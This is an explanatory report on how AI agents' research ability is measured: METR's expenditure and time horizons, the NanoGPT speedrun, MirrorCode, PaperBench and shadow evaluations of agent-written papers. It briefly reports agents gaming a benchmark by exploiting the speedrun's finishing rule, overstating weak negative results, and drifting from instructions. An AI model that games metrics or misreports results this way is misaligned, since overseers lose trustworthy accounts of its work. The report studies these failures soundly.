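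Anthropic warns that the speed-up on this task depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Specialists have already worked on the code for frontier models for years, so it probably leaves much less room for improvement. A 52-fold speed-up on this task therefore does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

The gain also applies to only one kind of work. By Amdahl's law, if optimising code took up a tenth of research time, even instant optimisation would make research only 1.11 times as fast. The task has a fixed goal and a fixed measure of success, so it doesn't test choosing goals, where Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and people. Still, the result shows that an agent can repeatedly change code, run it and measure the effect without help, and get better results than a person gets in a day. The agent has therefore automated a real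 part of research engineering, though one with unusually good feedback.

### Comparing by money instead of hours

Agents and people given equal hours can still have very unequal resources. A tester can give an agent more GPUs to run experiments in parallel, which improves its score per hour even though the agent itself is no better. In July, METR (2026) therefore proposed comparing agents and people at equal cost, counting wages, the cost of running the model and the computing power for experiments. A company faces the same choice when it decides whether to spend its next dollar on agents or people.

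METR's measure is the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. To find the horizon, testers plot improvement against spending for the agent and for people, then find the spending at which the two curves cross.

The curves cross because returns to spending fall faster for agents than for people. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but sending it out again gains little because it can't reach the rest. This would explain why an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 does not achieve twice as much with $2,000, and why agents in RE-Bench led on short time budgets but fell behind people on long ones.

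A sensible manager would switch from the agent to a person before reaching the horizon. At the horizon, the agent's total gain equals a person's, but the last dollars spent on the agent have bought less improvement than a person would have achieved with them. The best time to switch is when the next dollar would buy the same improvement from either. METR calls the money saved up to that point the *cost saving*. It considers this a slightly better measure of an agent's economic value, but harder to estimate and explain.

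Another METR note from the same month (METR, 2026) describes two simpler measures, the score an agent reaches at a fixed level of spending and the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The second works only if the agent can reach that score. Neither measure alone is enough to determine whether paying a person would have been better value for money.

Cost also affects how to read trends in the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an agent completes with a stated probability. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. In a post responding to such worries, Redwood Research says that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of human labour, and that this share has not risen. If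 so, agents are cheap on tasks they can do, and the interesting question is how far their ability extends as the budget grows.

### The price of one per cent

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Some of their ideas have spread well beyond the contest, including Muon, a now widely used method for updating a model's weights during training.

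To draw the human curve, METR estimated how much work a typical improvement took. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the contributors' own figures by a factor of 1.58. Correcting for this gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1%.

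This price is probably too low. Contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and the records do not show the work of people who never succeeded. One of the two interviewees also estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records. METR also left out the contributors' spending on computing power, but this was only around $3,000 to $4,000 each in total.

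METR then had six models start from record 78 (March 2026, 85.56 seconds) and work without help. Each agent could use 32 GPUs and spend about $10,000 over five days. The agents' own measurements showed progress for every model, but when METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At the assumed price, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

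The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas acceptable. Those ideas accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads training data, but described the agents' changes in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes exploited details of the contest's finishing rule, such as by stopping as soon as the model reached the required quality, and would be of little use to anyone training a different model.

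The horizon also depends strongly on the assumed price of human work. METR recalculated it with a lower and a higher price. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the improvement at which the agent matches the person.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Improvement there | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Improvement there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
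| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the improvement should be less sensitive to the price than the horizon is. This holds between the two higher prices, where the horizon grows fourfold and the improvement hardly changes. At the lowest price, both fall sharply and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. METR's estimate is probably too low, so the true price is more likely to be above $2,500 than below it, and the sharp fall is the less likely case. Even so, a single figure such as $3,300 suggests more precision than the method has.

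METR concludes that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. The test setup may explain part of this, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have increased the largest speed-up. The result also predates GPT-6 Astra and does not cover what a person and an agent could achieve together.

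Claude's 52-fold gain and the 1.5% on NanoGPT come from different models and different tasks, so they do not measure the same thing. The contest's history may explain the gap between them. Its first 18 or so records cost human contributors only about $200 for each 1% gain, because they mostly used techniques that others had already developed. Later gains cost more than ten times as much, since contributors increasingly had to invent new techniques. A test that starts from unoptimised code therefore mainly measures how well an agent applies known techniques, while one that starts from a record measures whether it can find new ones. An agent could improve enormously on the first kind of test before making much progress on the second.

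### The cost of human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of skilled people on the same task under stated conditions. The 71 attempts for RE-Bench took 568 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at METR's later rate of $150 an hour, excluding GPUs. At that rate, having ten experts spend a month (160 hours) on each of seven tasks would cost almost $1.7 million in wages. Few qualified people could take a month off from their jobs, and those who could might not be typical of researchers at a frontier developer.

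A public contest offers a cheaper baseline because people have already done the work. METR estimates that the NanoGPT records took about 1,650 hours of human effort, worth some $250,000. An earlier note, METR (2026), argues that such contests are most useful when the task resembles real AI research, many contributors have built up a long history of progress, and agents can compete under similar conditions. However, testers have to reconstruct the human effort from memory and code, whereas RE-Bench measured it directly. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of work, while a model's estimate was about seven.

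Public contests also publish their solutions, which models can remember. When METR started agents from an older NanoGPT record, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed specific improvements that it remembered from later records. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but that record may already include other agents' work, which leaves fewer easy improvements to find. METR chose record 78 as a compromise, since an AI had produced at least one of the earlier records. Developers might also train their models on the contest, which would make agents look better than they are on new problems.

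### How much of research fits the format

An optimisation task needs an agreed goal, steady progress and a cheap way to check results. METR warns that choosing problems with these properties simplifies AI research and could overstate how useful agents are. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of variants, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650. By contrast, a developer may not learn whether a new training method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on computing power. It has to decide whether to take that risk based on small, ambiguous experiments, and faster trial and error helps much less with that decision.

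Some real research fits this format. METR expects that improvements to the later stages of training, and to the efficiency of finished models, often take few resources to check, and developers already test methods on small runs before using them in large ones. Agents could therefore automate a valuable part of the work before they can handle the rest. Optimisation tasks are a good way to detect this early automation, provided that the starting code is hard to improve. They reveal little about whether agents can choose a goal, or decide what to do when no number measures it. Testing those abilities requires open-ended research questions.

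In a little over a year, RE-Bench went from a test that favoured people on long time budgets to one that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always passes. A developer that relied on low RE-Bench scores to rule out automation would need another argument for such a model. The expenditure horizon postpones this problem, because testers can always start from the newest record. But if agents stop falling behind people as budgets grow, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier work, AI research would be automated by many definitions, including those in several developers' safety policies. If it happened only on the speedrun, it would show that people are no longer the better investment for one well-measured problem.

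## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

Optimisation tasks measure how far an agent can improve a program, but much research engineering consists of tasks that an agent either completes or fails, such as repairing a broken data pipeline. METR compares these tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given chance of success. METR usually reports it for a 50% or 80% chance.

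The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon refer to how long people take, which serves only as a measure of difficulty, and not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From human times to a horizon

The current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five come from RE-Bench, 66 are very short, and the other 157 come from HCAST, METR's collection of longer software tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the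 ordinary mean is. If no human attempt succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

An agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Agents pass most short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as

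p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely, giving less weight to each task that has many near-copies in the suite.

Suppose agent A makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths. It succeeds 19 times at 15 minutes, 16 at one hour, 10 at four hours and 4 at 16 hours. The best fit is very close to h = 4 hours and β = 1. The table compares A with agent B, which has the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve.

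| Human time | Success of agent A (β = 1) | Success of agent B (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| **80% horizon** | **1 hour** | **24 minutes** |

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/β, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter when the curve is flat. Real agents resemble B. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

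### Which horizon matters without supervision

If nobody checks an agent's work, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon, but even 80% is a lenient standard. In a five-step project where each step depends on the one before, an agent that succeeds at each step 50% of the time finishes the project 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes it 33% of the time.

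If a program can check the result, an agent with a 50% success rate can retry when it fails, but retrying helps less than you might expect from that rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With perfect checking and unlimited attempts, it would complete only about two thirds of them.

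Unsupervised research would often need reliability higher than 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve to 99% is no substitute, because the estimate it gives, about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, mostly reflects the shape of the curve.

### Results and doubling times

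METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used more tasks than before to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons of six of them.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
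| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 minutes to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks, and the previous version of the suite gave 109 days since 2024. With the new tasks, the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

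In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in these estimates. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated the horizons of the newest models. The correction lowered these horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

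Another criticism is that the scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the 89-day trend starts within this range and may partly reflect how easy progress is there.

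However, progress stayed fast after the horizon passed 30 minutes. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon rose from one hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 12 hours (Opus 4.6), doubling about every 100 days. With a more cautious estimate of seven hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is still only about four months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another weakness, the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

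### Why the test stops working at 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none that takes over 30 hours. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, while the rest have estimates. METR's analysis suggests that a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

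Testers can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. If it passes most of the longest ones, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. Results on short tasks can then affect the estimate in unexpected ways. When METR counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

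A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the 34 tasks with public instructions and solutions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and attributes the change to the small number of tasks.

For early warning, the important question is how much progress could take place above the limit. A month-long project is about 167 working hours, if a working year has 2,000. The number of doublings from 16 hours is

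log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

Progress from two-day projects to month-long ones would take about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, or 13 to 14 months at four months per doubling. Throughout that time, a 50% reading from Time Horizon 1.1 could not reliably distinguish a model that handles two-day projects from one that handles month-long ones. If the best models reached 16 hours in spring 2026, at these rates they would reach month-long projects between early and mid-2027.

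The 80% horizon would stay within the range of the existing tasks for longer. If its ratio to the 50% horizon stayed the same as for Opus 4.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 16 hours. A developer with only those tasks could therefore use the 80% horizon to follow progress over most of the gap. The 80% horizon is also imprecise, since other reasonable curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models.

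Time-horizon results also arrive late. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes its estimate only once the model is public, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for a while. METR skips some models altogether. In August 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### MirrorCode and projects that take weeks

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but each one is expensive to design and to time on people. Basing tasks on existing programs avoids part of this cost. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the first results of a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees.

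The benchmark has 25 target programs, from Unix utilities to cryptography. The best-known target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt it for the April announcement. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 later rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

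At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, so agents may already be able to complete month-long projects of this kind. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun, the human work would cost $12,000 to $102,000, at least 48 times as much as the agent. But the two ends of the range are three doublings of the time horizon apart, or about nine months to a year of progress. Testers therefore can't get a precise horizon from long tasks unless they also know how long those tasks take people.

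Budgets also matter more on longer tasks. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, whereas one of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. An agent whose budget ran out after the first day would appear less capable than it is. Even with large budgets, agents failed many tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with a solve rate of 56%.

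Since the programs are open source, models may have seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did. It concluded that memorisation did not explain most of the success, though it could have contributed.

A harder problem is that agents can answer nearly every question about what the new program should do by consulting the original. METR suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on Time Horizon 1.1 because the specifications are precise and checkable, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for measurable features that explain which of METR's older tasks agents find difficult. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks on several factors, but the paper concluded that simple, objective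 properties do not easily describe what agents are unusually good at. Testers therefore cannot just correct for MirrorCode's clean specifications. The MirrorCode results show that length alone no longer stops agents, which is important for early warning, but they do not show that agents can do a month of research.

### Objections to the time horizon

METR's tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so METR rejects reading its chart as a forecast for all office work. Some readers still treat it as one, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined nine other benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of growth but very different horizons. The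 narrow range of tasks matters less for AI research than for most professions, because so much of the work is software. But the tasks leave out choosing a research question and deciding whether a surprising result is real.

Clean specifications are a more serious problem. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten standards. METR acknowledges that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running tests. In March 2026, METR also reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

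Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data now show much shorter horizons on real research. OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, although METR's results had reached the 16-hour limit months earlier. Part of this gap arises because METR's human times come from professionals who start with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. A task that takes an experienced OpenAI researcher three hours might take them much longer. For this reason, METR says its times probably overstate what an expert needs. This difference makes the two horizons hard to compare, but Naam's concern remains, because a company that automates research needs agents to do the work its own staff would do.

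The intervals are also very wide. For Opus 4.5, the first published estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound above 20 hours. METR said it thought the upper bound reflected the shortage of long tasks rather than the model's real ability. Adding such tasks in January brought the upper bound down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that intervals this wide make it hard to show that a new model is better than the last. METR replied that most of the uncertainty concerns the tasks, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally significant. Similarly, an exam may be easier than intended and still rank the students correctly. This is a good defence of comparisons between models, but it helps less with a safety threshold stated in hours, because a shared error could put every model on the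 wrong side of the threshold.

### The November 2026 update

METR extended the test on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do well, where their judgement falls short, lifecycle costs and the growth trend. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to Time Horizon 1.1, not to the extended test. With the new tasks, some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

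The update also includes more open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise says that agents can rebuild programs that would take people weeks but are significantly weaker at challenges that need strategic judgement.

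Designing an evaluation is AI research, so this failure is better evidence against full automation than a failure on another coding task would be. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for more realistic tests, described the move towards creative evaluations as a welcome change. But if every design counts as useless, a model that narrowly missed gets the same score as one that got nowhere. An early-warning test needs to measure that difference, for instance by having researchers rank the models' designs against those of junior and senior colleagues.

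## Testing agents on open-ended research questions

Automatic scoring is quick and cheap and applies the same standard to every model, so it is good for tracking progress. But it does not measure how well an agent chooses a question, judges a result or gives up on a dead end. Testing these abilities takes expert readers, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

### The same code, scored twice

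In METR's *Research Update* (2025), automatic scoring and human review gave very different results for the same work. METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per change on average. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

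The agent's work on four of the 15 tasks passed every test. In all four cases the agent hadn't written adequate tests of its own, in three the documentation was poor, and in three the code broke formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work. The agent could have saved a maintainer a lot of time, but it automated none of the 15 tasks.

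With only 15 submissions, none of them acceptable, the true share of acceptable submissions could still be as high as 18%. The projects also have unusually strict standards, METR used a basic agent, and its staff rather than the maintainers judged the code. METR later found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified, which suggests the gap is smaller but still large. METR also expected such a gap because of how companies train models. If companies reward models for passing automatic checks, models will probably improve fastest at whatever a program can check.

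### Grading a replication piece by piece

A rubric, or list of specific requirements, can extend scoring to work that no single test covers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built for OpenAI from 20 ICML 2024 papers. An agent reads a paper and has to reproduce its results with code written from scratch. It may not look at the paper's original code and is not shown the rubric.

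Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the replication of the whole paper, which branches into the main contributions, then into individual experiments, and finally into items that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 such items in total. Some items require code that looks correct, others require that the code ran when the graders started it on a fresh machine, and the rest require results that match the paper's. Each item passes or fails, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

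Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. For the main contribution, the agent writes correct code (weight 1) and runs it (weight 1), but the results don't match the paper's (weight 2), so the agent scores 50%. It scores 100% on the minor contribution. Its total score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%, although it failed to reproduce the paper's main result. Partial credit makes gradual progress visible, but a high score doesn't mean that the agent has replicated the paper.

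A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does the grading. To check its accuracy, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the grades item by item. The model they chose, o3-mini, matched the human grades on about 83% of items and cost $66 per attempt. Its F1 score, which reflects both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was also 0.83. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of items, but a grader that is consistently too generous would inflate every score.

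In the first results, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours (counting the best of three attempts per paper), while o1 scored 26.6%. The o1 agent led at first but made little progress after the first hour.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and there seems to be no published score on the full benchmark for a 2026 model. Later scores can be misleading because some studies use a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. With the same agent software, o1 scored 43.4% on the cheaper version and 24.4% on the full one. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of the cheaper version and stopped its agents after an hour.

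PaperBench covers the middle of a research project. The original researchers had already chosen the question, planned the experiments and found out that the method worked. An agent that scored 100% would have shown great engineering skill, but it would not have had to decide what was worth trying.

### Shadow evaluations

Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by submitting the papers it writes to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. The system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Such a result is weak evidence of reliability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

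*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced another method, the *shadow evaluation*. Testers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

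Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm has to detect when the model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

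Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a computer, internet access, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for GPUs. It also had a second agent that reviewed its drafts and external AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline from five days to six. Apart from that, people intervened only to fix a software fault and to ask for clearer writing. The original authors then rejected both papers.

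| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 out of 6 (reject)** | **1 out of 6 (strong reject)** |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. No agent got stuck in errors it couldn't fix, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of a survey beforehand had expected that to happen. The agents' literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

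The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulties. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes. The first was poor judgement of what publishable research requires. The agents tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

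The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they needed a better experiment. Similarly, they did not backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent had ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and had 110 hours left, but never started again with a new one.

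The other two failures concern managing a long project. The agents had a poor sense of their resources and spent less than half of their model budgets, which may partly be an elicitation problem. They also drifted from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

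In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees worried that an agent might report failure and nobody could tell whether the method or the agent was at fault. The TabPFN paper is a good example of this problem. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried do not work, so he could tell that its individual results were right but its general conclusion was unfounded. A manager without that experience would have had to repeat much of the research to know this.

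### How far two rejections can be trusted

To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The new agent did clearly better in finding a real dataset for its tests, but its experiments were still too small and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper. The failures are therefore less likely to come from a fault in one model or one program, although the repeat covered only one of the two questions.

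The study covered only two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other kinds of AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, wrote in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper", a paper the agent had never seen. His formal objections, such as that the choice of traits was arbitrary, do not depend on any such preference, and the AI reviewer had also raised several of them.

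The design also has no human baseline. The original researchers had months and far more computing power, so nobody knows how a good researcher would have done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budget unused. That seems right for these agents, but a future agent with better judgement might be limited by the deadline.

The study's leaders are not neutral either. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. The paper says that some of the core team consider imminent, runaway self-improvement unlikely. The leaders recruited collaborators with other views, collected forecasts in advance and published the reviews. The collaborators' median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of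 at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first conclusions.

### When the agents have a score to improve

Within weeks of this study, another using the same model reached a much more favourable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents had to invent training methods without copying answers from a stronger model.

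Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and posted the result to a shared leaderboard and forum. The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving one benchmark at the expense of another. They also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

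The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

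The comparison gives the agents a considerable advantage. The researchers had one attempt each and could not run experiments, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The geometric mean also puts untested ideas at a heavy disadvantage, since a researcher could not know that one benchmark had failed to improve. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the agents found methods that work.

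Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and raised the early version's score in an automated safety audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. Since Sonnet 5 used the same audit to guide its search, the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more on problems that the audit doesn't cover.

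### Why a measurable goal may make the difference

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the different results. Neither study suggests that a lack of initial ideas was the main problem. The reviewers of the shadow evaluations liked the agents' first hypotheses, and Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

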